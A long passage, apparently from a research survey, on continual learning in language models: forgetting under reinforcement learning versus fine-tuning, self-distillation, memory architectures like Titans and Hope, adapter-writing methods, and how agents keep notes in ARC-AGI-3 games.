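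They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its old behaviour. To study this, they trained a tiny network to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. For an odd digit, it could answer with any odd number.

Suppose the network is shown a 7 and, before training, answers "2" with probability 60%, "7" with 30% and "1" with 10% (the numbers are invented). Reinforcement learning rewards both odd answers. If it removes the wrong answer and keeps the others in the same proportion, the network ends up with 75% on "7" and 25% on "1". Suppose instead that someone fine-tunes the network on examples that label every odd digit "1". The network then also gets the task right, but it has to stop answering "7", which was three times as likely as "1" before training.

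The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of such a change. For old probabilities $p$ and new probabilities $q$, it is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $y$. The first change comes to $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$ and the second to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning arrives at the smallest change that solves the task. Fine-tuning moves as far as its labels happen to require.

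The divergence predicted forgetting well, and slightly better with the old and new probabilities swapped in the formula. A curve fitted to the swapped version accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the tiny network and 71% in the language models. The distance the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the tiny network, depending on the distance measure. The two-weight example shows why distance can mislead, since $(0, 1)$ is closer to $(1, 1)$ than $(0, 2)$ is, but only $(0, 1)$ forgets task A.

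To test this explanation directly, they worked out which correct labels for the digits were closest to the network's existing answers and fine-tuned it on those. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Learning from its own answers therefore seems to protect a model by keeping the changes small, and well-chosen answers from outside can do the same.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025), a separate study from about the same time, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. But in its experiments the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting therefore has better support than the proposed law linking forgetting to divergence. Shenfeld and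 colleagues say they don't know why large changes on a new task damage old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, which is a drawback for new ideas. If the model finds the right answer once in a million attempts, it needs about a million attempts to get its first reward. It may produce an idea very unlike its training data even less often.

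### From the context window into the weights

One way to get a new idea into a model's weights is to put it in the context window first. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher's context contains a question and a worked answer or source text, while the student's contains only the question. The student writes an answer, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its next-token probabilities at every token closer to the teacher's.

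This is a form of consolidation, because the student gradually learns to behave as if it had the teacher's extra text. The student also trains on its own answers, so the changes should be fairly small. In a test with software tools, the model solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and 100% with one, so the student had plenty to learn from the teacher.

The test of new facts used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which could not have been in the model's original training data. Some questions were directly about the disasters, and others were indirect, such as which countries had needed international humanitarian aid that year.

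| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the context window, no training | 91% | 100% |

Training on the articles alone taught the model very little, even though models learn most of what they know by training on text. Self-distillation nearly matched a model that was always given the right article. The new weights therefore removed the need to find the article, but did not give the model a better grasp of it than having the article available.

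Self-distillation also preserved old skills. Before training, the model averaged 65.5% on six general benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions lowered that average to 53.4% and cut the score on an instruction-following test from 74% to 35%. Self-distillation on the same questions lowered the average only to 64.5%, and the model answered 70% of chemistry questions correctly, compared with 66% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn, it largely kept each skill while learning the next.

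The method needs about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Another possible weakness, according to *iSDFT*, a follow-up from September 2026, is that the original method pulls the student all the way towards the teacher at every token. *iSDFT* calls this a "maximum-plasticity choice" and proposes a target between the student and the teacher, so that the developer can decide how much the model changes.

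The disaster test also depended on help from a stronger model. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers, and when the teacher saw the article but not the answer, the student's score on direct questions fell from 89% to 75%. If an idea is new to everyone, no stronger model can write the exercises, so the learner would have to write its own.

A more basic limit is that the student can learn only what the teacher understands from its context. With a model of 3 billion weights, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, because the model was too weak to learn much from a demonstration. Byrnes's objection therefore still applies, since a model that can't understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context window can't teach it to a copy of itself.

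But it might not have to learn the whole textbook at once. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so what the student learns from the first chapter could help the teacher understand the second. A process like this would let a model build on an idea through its weights, much as Byrnes's student does between September and November. Shenfeld and colleagues did not try this. Their three skills were unrelated, and the articles about disasters did not build on one another.

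### Reciting a fact and using it

A model may be able to repeat a new fact without being able to use it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* with invented facts, most of which contradicted ordinary knowledge. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked models to state each fact, apply it, and combine it with something the models already knew. For example, to say whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model has to remember that liquid nitrogen is extremely cold and conclude that the container would melt.

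They graded each answer twice. The lenient grade required only the relevant fact, while the strict grade required the right conclusion. An answer stating that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, but not what happens to the container, passes only the lenient grade.

Qwen3 models trained on the same sentence over and over scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on lenient scoring than on strict scoring. They could often recite a fact that they could not use. When the training contained 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Training on the repeated sentence for eight times as long did not help the models use the fact.

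Next, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty facts, one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. Its answers passed strict grading on 1% of questions when each fact had been taught as a repeated sentence, and on 46% when each had been taught with varied examples. With a second set of facts, the results were 3% and 37%.

To test whether varied examples help a model retain a fact, researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, varying the training for the first fact independently of the training for the rest. How well the model retained the first fact depended on how it learned the later ones.

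| First fact learned from | Ten later facts from repeated sentences | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages are strict scores on the first fact, measured at the end. A narrow lesson seems to damage whatever the model learned before it, no matter how well. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because repeating one sentence moves the weights further than varied examples do.

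The forgotten facts had not entirely disappeared. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from a repeated sentence, yet it typically retained 69% of the increase in log probability that training had given to the sentence stating the fact. Most of its wrong answers contained material from facts it had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost access to the old facts without losing the facts themselves, but they did not show that the facts could be recovered.

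A form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers, helped less here than one might expect. The model scored 27% to 31% on the earlier facts, compared with 46% after ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. These results may not conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, because the teacher in this study had only the fact and no worked answer. But they suggest that the quality of the training material can matter more than the training method.

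Training on the twenty facts also damaged the model's other abilities. Even with varied examples, its average score on a short general test of mathematics, knowledge and formatting fell from 81% to 62%. Nobody would accept that loss in exchange for twenty facts, and a new employee has to learn far more than that. But the study deliberately left out replay, which made a large difference for Liu and colleagues, and it used small models and facts that contradicted what the models had already learned. It therefore shows that a simple series of updates works badly, but not how well a careful developer could do.

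The questions about Zorvathine test whether a model can use a fact, which falls well short of forming a concept. The model had already learned about melting and cooling, and the new fact only connected them in an unusual way. Liu and colleagues report success on a slightly harder task, where a model combined two facts from separate sentences to reach a conclusion that its training material never stated. They also taught models about unfamiliar programming libraries. The models got better at recognising the correct names of the settings, but it is still an open question whether they could write working programs with the libraries.

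None of these experiments used a new idea whose definition depended on another new idea. A suitable test would take a model that had never been trained on matrices or eigenvectors, train the concept of a matrix into its weights, then that of an eigenvector, and then ask it about the migrating birds. If the model answered correctly, replay and varied examples would be enough to teach it at least a short chain of concepts.

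### Testing a model that has changed

Before a company releases a model, it checks the model for mistakes and dangerous behaviour, but the results apply only to the weights it tested. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as saying that if a model keeps learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". The fall from 81% to 62% in the twenty-fact study shows how much a model can change without anyone intending it. If a model learned from every conversation, users could also teach it bad behaviour on purpose.

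Liu and colleagues argue that the main cost of continual learning for a company is repeating tests after each update, not computing time. Outside audits, customers' own checks and published benchmark scores all refer to a specific model file. Any ordinary update produces a different file, which has to be tested again. If each customer's model learned separately, the company would have a separate file to test for each customer.

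Liu and colleagues' own method partly addresses this problem. Developers often shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. If the nearest levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. The method lets each weight move only within the range that rounds to its original level, so rounding the updated weights gives back exactly the original shrunken model. The company can store the update separately and remove it if something goes wrong.

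Being able to undo an update makes mistakes less harmful, but it does not show that the updated model is safe to use. Liu and colleagues accept that the model people use behaves differently from the one in the file, and that the old test results don't carry over to it. After six sets of new material, one of their models scored 13.7 percentage points lower on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and most of that loss came with the first set.

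## Can a network be built to keep learning while it is used?

Developers normally update a finished model by training it again and then putting the new version into use. To avoid that interruption, some researchers build networks in which one part changes its own weights as it processes text, while everything else stays fixed. The fixed part includes the weights that control how the changing part updates. Developers set those weights during ordinary training on many texts, so the network learns in advance how to learn during use.

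Researchers call this test-time training, and in 2024 Yu Sun and colleagues built layers that work this way. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) developed the idea further at Google. Its networks use ordinary attention for recent text and a small extra network, called the memory, for older text. Unlike the key-value cache, which grows with the text, the memory has a fixed size, so it has to compress what it stores.

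### One update in Titans

For each token, represented by a vector $x_t$, fixed weights produce a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as they would in attention. The memory $M$ then has to learn to output $v_t$ when it receives $k_t$. Its error on the new token is

$$\ell(M_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2 .$$

The gradient of this error, $g_t = \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$, shows how to change the memory's weights to reduce it. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient the "surprise", because it tends to be large when the token is unlike what the memory has stored. The update is

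$$S_t = -\theta_t\, g_t + \eta_t S_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = S_t + (1 - \alpha_t)\, M_{t-1} .$$

Here $S_t$ is the change to the memory. $\theta_t$ sets the weight of the new surprise, and $\eta_t$ carries over part of the previous change, so a surprising token also affects how the memory stores the tokens just after it. The decay term $\alpha_t$ erases a fraction of the old memory. To read from the memory, the network turns the current token into a query $q_t$ and computes $M(q_t)$, without changing any weights.

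Suppose the memory is a single number $m$, which starts at 0 and outputs $mk$. A token arrives with $k = 1$ and $v = 2$, and the settings are $\theta = 0.25$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The gradient is $2k(mk - v) = -4$, so $S = 1$ and $m$ becomes 1. A query of 1 now returns 1, halfway to the correct value of 2. If the same pair comes again, the gradient is only $-2$, but half of the previous change carries over, so the new change is again 1 and $m$ becomes $0.9 + 1 = 1.9$. If only the decay acts over the next ten tokens, $m$ falls to $1.9 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.66$.

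A real network computes $\alpha_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\theta_t$ afresh for every token, so it can clear the memory when the subject changes or turn off the decay to keep something important. *Decision Titan* (2026), which adapts the design to reinforcement learning, describes the rules for setting these values as "learnt in the outer loop", meaning in ordinary training. When Behrouz and colleagues removed the decay, which lets the memory forget, its accuracy on long texts fell from 93% to 86%.

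This design also weakens one of the arguments about serial depth. A Titans memory depends on its own earlier state at the same layer, so a chain of computation can grow with the text without moving up a layer. Behrouz and colleagues give a theorem that Titans can solve problems outside TC⁰, the class of problems to which a transformer is limited if it answers immediately. But a memory at layer 20 still stores only what the layers below it produce. If a model first represents the concept of an eigenvector at layer 90, as in the example based on Byrnes's argument, the memory does not carry that concept down to the first layer, where processing of the next token starts.

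The Titans models had between 170 million and 760 million weights, tiny by current standards. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best rival that combined attention with a compressed memory. In the hardest of three tests that involved finding a hidden item in 16,000 tokens, one version succeeded 95% of the time, while three rivals that relied on compression alone scored zero. Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans can handle texts of more than two million tokens.

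They published these results without the code. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, explains that the missing code and several unclear design choices made the results hard to reproduce.

Titans has a bigger problem with sustaining an idea. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up, points out that learning does not typically carry over to a new context "once the memory is cleared". The memory is made of weights, but in practice it behaves more like a context window. A user who explains a new concept on Monday would have to explain it again on Tuesday, unless the software saved the memory's state and reloaded it.

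### Parts that change at different speeds

A transformer combines two extremes. Attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, never change during use. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose filling the gap with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with weights $\theta$ and an interval of $C$ tokens stays the same until $C$ tokens have passed, and then changes by

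$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta; x_t),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the error in predicting the next token and $\eta_t$ is now the step size.

For example, one block might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. Suppose a user introduces some new notation and then spends 10,000 tokens on something else. The fast block has updated twenty times and may have lost the notation, but the slow block has not yet updated again, so it still has the notation if it stored it earlier. Training also links the blocks' starting weights, which lets the fast block recover lost knowledge. This resembles the brain's fast and slow learning systems, except that the designer chooses the number of speeds.

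The prototype, called Hope, puts this chain after a modified Titans memory that also updates the parts that produce its keys and values. Behrouz and colleagues trained versions with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights and compared them with transformers and other designs. The first two rows of the table are for the larger version, and the last two come from separate training runs.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
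|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 17.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| Average of eight language and common-sense tests | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Finding one number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Finding the right item among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |

A perplexity of 18 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 18 equally likely options. Hope predicts text better than the transformer but is much worse at finding a particular item in it. This is expected, because Hope compresses what it reads, while a transformer keeps every key and can look up the exact one. A second version of Hope, with ordinary attention in place of the Titans memory, scored 60.8% on the test with several similar items, about the same as the transformer. The slow blocks therefore don't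 harm retrieval, but they don't replace attention either.

Hope does keep track of a changing state better than the transformer, as in the problem of the ball under the cups. On one such task, which depends on whether a count is odd or even, Hope scored 100% and the transformer scored at most 46%.

None of these results shows that a network has accumulated concepts. The paper comes closest with a translation test in Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers. Ordinary in-context learning did far worse when a model learned both languages in succession than when it learned only one. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the single-language result. Behrouz and colleagues also converted Llama models with up to 8 billion weights to the new design and had them sort short texts into a growing number of categories. The converted models beat both in-context learning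 and elastic weight consolidation.

These are good signs that memory at several speeds reduces forgetting. But the tests check whether a model can retain several things at once, whereas the student with her matrices has to use one thing to understand the next. Learning Kalamang doesn't require knowing Manchu, and a new category of bank enquiry doesn't depend on the previous one. Even on forgetting, Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results did not resolve the problem.

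### Writing a passage into the weights

Other researchers keep the standard transformer and look for better ways to move a text from the context window into its weights. Most of them use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA .$$

If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With $B$ of size $4{,}000 \times 8$ and $A$ of size $8 \times 4{,}000$, the correction needs only 64,000. This kind of correction is called an adapter, and software can store it separately or merge it into the model.

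In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues presented SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which might be a list of the passage's implications. A training program updates a copy of the model on the self-edit, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that led to good answers, so the model learns to write better ones. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, this raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. SEAL's self-edits also worked better than training material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

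The SEAL result suggests that a model can learn to write its own exercises. This matters because a learner with a truly new idea may have no stronger model to write them. However, SEAL's training still needed questions with known answers.

In principle, a self-edit could be any program that changes the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL limits self-edits to training data and a few training settings. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports a more radical version from November 2026, in which Jiajun Fan and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights study its failures on mathematics problems and edit its weights directly. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. The edit weakened an internal direction that separated finished answers from those that ran out of space, so the model may have just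 learned to finish more often, which would be useful but would not be a new mathematical idea.

A single good update is of limited use if the next one ruins it. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, tested SEAL's procedure on 100 passages in a row and found that almost nothing survived. Their own system, SCoL, has the model choose where to make each change. It reads a passage and lists up to ten of its 28 layers, and the training program adds adapters to those layers only. During SCoL's training, the program tries ten such lists for each passage and scores each one by

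$$r = u - \lambda f,$$

where $u$ is accuracy on the current passage, $f$ is the average loss of accuracy on earlier passages, and $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting matters. With $\lambda = 1$, a list that gives 40% on the new passage but costs 10 percentage points on the old ones scores 0.3. The program keeps the best update and moves on to the next passage with the changed model. After 50 passages, it returns to the starting model and trains it to prefer the kinds of choices that scored well.

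Wang and colleagues then tested each method on 100 new passages, using a model with 7 billion weights.

| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Training on all passages together | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| SEAL's procedure, one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
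| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

SCoL retained far more than SEAL, and the penalty for forgetting clearly helped. But the model did not accumulate knowledge. After 100 updates, it answered fewer questions about the earlier passages correctly than it would have if it had never read any of them. Learning which layers to update helped the model take in each new passage, but made almost no difference to retention compared with always choosing the last ten. Wang and colleagues did not use replay, which might have changed the outcome.

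SCoL looks better on LongBench v2, a test with questions about very long texts. The program fed each text to the model in pieces of about 2,000 tokens, and the model then had to answer without seeing the text. On texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it scored 42.3%, compared with 38.0% for a model with the whole text in its context window and 32.5% for one with no text. On texts up to twice as long, the scores were 37.0%, 35.5% and 29.5%. These results suggest that about 8 to 32 updates on a single text can be useful. However, there were only 40 shorter texts and 20 longer ones. Each longer text counts for 5 percentage points, so the 1.5-point lead on those texts is weak evidence.

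### A network that writes the weight change

SEAL and SCoL run a small training session for every passage. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train a second network to skip that step. It takes in the main model's internal vectors for a document and outputs an adapter in a single pass. Its training resembles self-distillation. If $c$ is the document, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer and $H(c)$ the adapter, the second network learns to minimise

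$$D\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta + H(c)}(y \mid x)\big),$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with the document in view and its answers with only the adapter. The second network practises on a very large number of documents, and then it can process new ones without further training.

The main model in most of the tests had 2 billion weights and a context window of 8,000 tokens. In one test, a long document contained a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042." The second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet with its adapters the main model recalled the number nearly perfectly from documents of up to 40,000 tokens. On SQuAD, the model with an adapter scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in its context window.

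Doc-to-LoRA's main attraction is speed, since it made an adapter in less than a second. On 100 SQuAD examples, Charakorn and colleagues also trained adapters in the ordinary way, with 100 practice questions per passage. This took more than ten minutes per adapter and reached 65% of the in-context score, compared with 87% for Doc-to-LoRA. They suggest that the second network has learned how a passage would change the weights after training on many more questions than there is normally time for. They also suspect that the network is biased toward treating every later question as one about the document. A lasting memory would also have to work when questions are about something else.

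Long documents reveal a limitation that matters more for building concepts. The second network splits them into chunks, processes each chunk independently and joins the results, which amounts to adding up the corrections:

$$BA = \sum_{k} B^{(k)} A^{(k)} .$$

If a textbook chapter on matrices is in one chunk and the chapter on eigenvectors is in another, the model reads the second chapter with its original weights, so nothing it learned about matrices can help. One could give the model the first adapter before it reads the second chapter, which would be much closer to how a student learns, but the published tests don't include this.

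Later work has started to combine and repeat such changes. *Latent Merger* (2026) merges the second network's intermediate results for several documents before turning them into one adapter. *vSFT* (2026) has an agent update its weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's spoken or written comments, which is closer to what Patel means by learning on the job. The supervisor decides what feedback the agent needs, so the agent is not learning entirely on its own.

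### How close this is to everyday use

Model size is becoming less of an obstacle. In October 2026, *Internalizer* described a network that writes adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, about twenty times larger than any earlier target for this kind of method. After reading a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the system predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than the model alone. The test supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step, so it measured something close to recitation. The experiments with invented facts showed that a model can recite a sentence without being able to use it.

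The number of updates in a row is a bigger problem. The main tests of Doc-to-LoRA and Internalizer use one document at a time and leave the original model unchanged, so they avoid forgetting mostly because no updates accumulate. SCoL makes 100 lasting changes, and its performance declines. An employee who learned a little each working day would need over 200 updates in the first year, many of which would depend on earlier ones. None of these systems has been tested on a sequence like that.

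Some people at the leading companies expected faster progress. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to the publication Transformer. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik were still describing AI systems that stop learning once they are in use, according to *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* in The Indian Express.

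There is no clear public evidence that any frontier model in late 2026 permanently updates its weights from its users' conversations. Companies rarely publish the details of their designs, though, so some models might. A memory like the one in Titans would be especially hard to detect from outside, because users could not easily distinguish it from a long context window.

Companies also have a commercial reason to wait. Goodhart told IBM that "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust", because customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work today. An adapter that a company can inspect, switch off or delete would probably be easier to sell than a network that keeps changing.

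## Do notes and retrieval let an AI agent build on its own experience?

An agent that keeps what it learns in files avoids the damage that weight updates can do, and people can read the files and undo bad entries. But the files help only if the right entry affects a later decision. This is unusually easy to observe in ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games for testing AI agents.

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers a few actions. Nobody explains the rules, the goal or what the actions do, so the player has to experiment. The only feedback is a score that rises when the player clears a level. Each game has six to ten levels, and a lesson from one level can help on the next or be completely wrong there.

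*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studied agents playing the 25 public games. The harness logged every action and board, and the agent could search the log by writing short programs. The agent also wrote its own notes. It kept only these files from one turn to the next, so the researchers could read everything it carried forward.

### One lesson, from first note to correction

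In a game called m0r0, the player steers two markers at once, and the horizontal controls are mirrored. On level 4, the agent discovers which action brings the markers together. The direction reverses on level 5 and again on level 6.

The agent first has to write its discovery down. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a survey from October 2026, identifies memory pollution as the typical failure at this step. An agent may record a lucky success as a strategy, or a temporary condition as a permanent one. The m0r0 agents recorded the direction as a fixed value. Checking that note against the log wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the note was true on level 4. The survey recommends recording where and when each lesson applies.

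Over time, the agent has to condense its notes. An earlier agent that Wu and colleagues built kept its memory entirely in prose and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. It had guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited, but it filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as established from then on. Summaries often fail this way, by turning thin evidence into a general claim and dropping its conditions. The survey cites research in which a memory became more useful and then less useful as a language model repeatedly rewrote it.

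Next, the agent has to find the lesson again. A search may return something similar but irrelevant to the decision, or newer entries may push the right one too far down the list. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, argue that external memory therefore doesn't remove the conflict between keeping old knowledge and gaining new knowledge. Old and new experiences compete for space in the context window instead of for the same weights. Retrieving too much can also do harm. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule for repairing one kind of programming error can end up in the prompt for an unrelated task and make the agent worse at it.

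In m0r0, the agents easily found the lesson but misapplied it. In all three runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the direction from level 4 into level 5, where it was wrong.

The notes worked badly for the last step, correction. In all seven runs that Wu and colleagues analysed, the agents added corrections without removing the original claim. In another game, an agent described the player as occupying two cells, then announced a "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION" to one cell, then restored the two-cell description eighty actions later. Both descriptions stayed in the file, and the agent marked neither as withdrawn. It could leave the contradiction in place because it could check the log to see which description was correct.

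The programs allowed a better repair. In two of the three Opus 5 runs, the agent replaced the fixed direction in m0r0 with a parameter that it had to supply on each level. On level 6, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent only changed the stored value, and it made the same mistake again on level 6. In the two successful runs, the agent had formed the small abstract concept that the game has a direction, which varies. It kept this concept and applied it to a new case, although its notes still listed the direction as a separate fact for each level.

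Agents also separated general rules from details when they rewrote programs. In a game called su15, one agent made its level 6 simulator by keeping the five functions from the level 5 version that contained the game's rules and replacing the four that contained the old level's layout. However, agents rewrote or reused only about a quarter of the programs they had written before a change of level. Only the Opus 5 runs copied or called earlier code on a later level without rewriting the whole program. The runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and a much smaller Qwen model did not, though the runs also differed in their instructions and settings.

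### Keeping episodes or keeping lessons

An agent can store episodes, which are records of what happened, or general lessons drawn from them. Episodes preserve the evidence but take up a lot of space and are slow to search. Lessons are shorter and apply more widely, so a mistaken lesson does more damage.

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed the kind of searchable log that Wu and colleagues used, and their results in *PRO-LONG* support keeping episodes. With a complete log, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, compared with 24.0% without one. Both versions could write notes. When the researchers deleted the agent's own files after every turn, the version with the log still scored 40.7%, while the other fell to 19.9%. Keeping notes therefore added about four points without the log and only half a point with it. In the game m0r0, the agent with the log scored 100%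 in all five runs, and the agent without it averaged 34.2%.

The log was useful only because the agent could search it well:

| What the agent could do with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search for patterns in the text | 27.2% |
| Also write and run Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than the one with every tool but no log. This fits a hypothesis in the October survey that memory is limited by the least reliable of four stages: the record has to survive, reach the context window, influence the agent's reasoning, and improve the result. Storing more records can even make things worse, because the search then has more irrelevant ones to sort through.

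But an agent with a log still has to work out the lessons again whenever it needs them. Ho, Si and colleagues (2025), in *ArcMemo*, tried to store the lessons instead. They used ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark of non-interactive puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

ArcMemo stores ideas separately so that the model can recombine them. For example, one puzzle might involve counting objects and drawing columns, another sorting objects and recolouring them, and a third counting and recolouring. A memory of complete solutions would store counting with drawing columns and recolouring with sorting, which doesn't match the third puzzle. Each ArcMemo entry has a description, clues about when it is relevant, and parameters. The "sort objects" entry, for instance, takes the sorting rule as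 a parameter, so it can cover sorting by size and by colour.

To add entries, a language model rewrites a solution in a simpler form, extracts the ideas, and creates new concepts or revises existing ones. When a new puzzle arrives, a reasoning model looks through the concepts and selects those that might help. The solver then writes a program and can test it on the example grids.

Ho and colleagues tested this on 100 puzzles with OpenAI's o4-mini, allowing two attempts per puzzle. For comparison, they ran the same model without memory and, separately, with a "cheatsheet", a single summary of earlier experience that the model always receives in full. In some tests, the model could also revise its programs after seeing them fail on the examples.

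| Memory | No retries | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| Cheatsheet | 57.7% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| ArcMemo | 59.3% | 67.3% | 70.8% |

Without retries, the model solved about four more puzzles out of 100 with ArcMemo than without memory. This is modest evidence, because the score without memory had a standard deviation of about three points. The gain shrank with retries, probably because the model could rediscover the ideas by itself. Selecting concepts was important, since the score without retries fell back to 55.2% when the model received all of them at once.

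Ho and colleagues also checked whether the stored concepts explained the new solutions. They compared the cheatsheet with the version of ArcMemo that supplied every concept, and each solved five puzzles that the other did not. They could link all five ArcMemo solutions to something in its memory, but only two of the cheatsheet's five. That makes luck a less likely explanation for ArcMemo's solutions, though it doesn't prove that the concepts caused them.

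For ArcMemo's main result, Ho and colleagues filled the memory with concepts from human-written solutions to 160 other puzzles and then left it unchanged, so the result doesn't test whether an agent can learn from its own experience. In a separate test, a simpler version added lessons from its own solutions after every ten puzzles. Without retries, it scored 56.0%, compared with 56.7% for a fixed memory. With two retries, it scored 70.0% compared with 67.7%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. ArcMemo is therefore better evidence that a model can use a library of abstract concepts than that it can build one.

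It also showed that the right level of generality is hard to choose. In a small trial with ten puzzles, the model solved four with the help of the most detailed concepts, and generally fewer as the concepts became vaguer. But very detailed concepts are harder to match to new puzzles. Retrieving concepts by similarity of wording, a common method, lowered the score in an early test because it mostly found irrelevant ones.

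### Does earlier work help with later work?

A good test of whether an agent builds on its experience needs tasks that depend on one another. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, complain that researchers usually improve an agent once on a fixed benchmark and report the gain as if it were permanent. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, criticize tests that put tasks in a sequence without checking how they are related. If an agent doesn't improve on such a sequence, its memory may be bad, or there may have been nothing from the earlier tasks to reuse.

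AGENTCL therefore builds sequences of tasks designed so that part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working is useful later. For example, an agent might write a date-reading function in one task and need it for a payroll program several tasks later. It compares these controlled sequences with naive ones, where nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful. The tasks cover programming, research and reasoning about language.

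The naive sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. The controlled sequences showed clearer differences in plasticity, meaning how well the agents gained from new experience. But on the naive sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made the agents worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that memory designs still need to better balance learning new things with reliably reusing old ones. Their diagnostic system, MemProbe, stores full interactions, insights and skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable.

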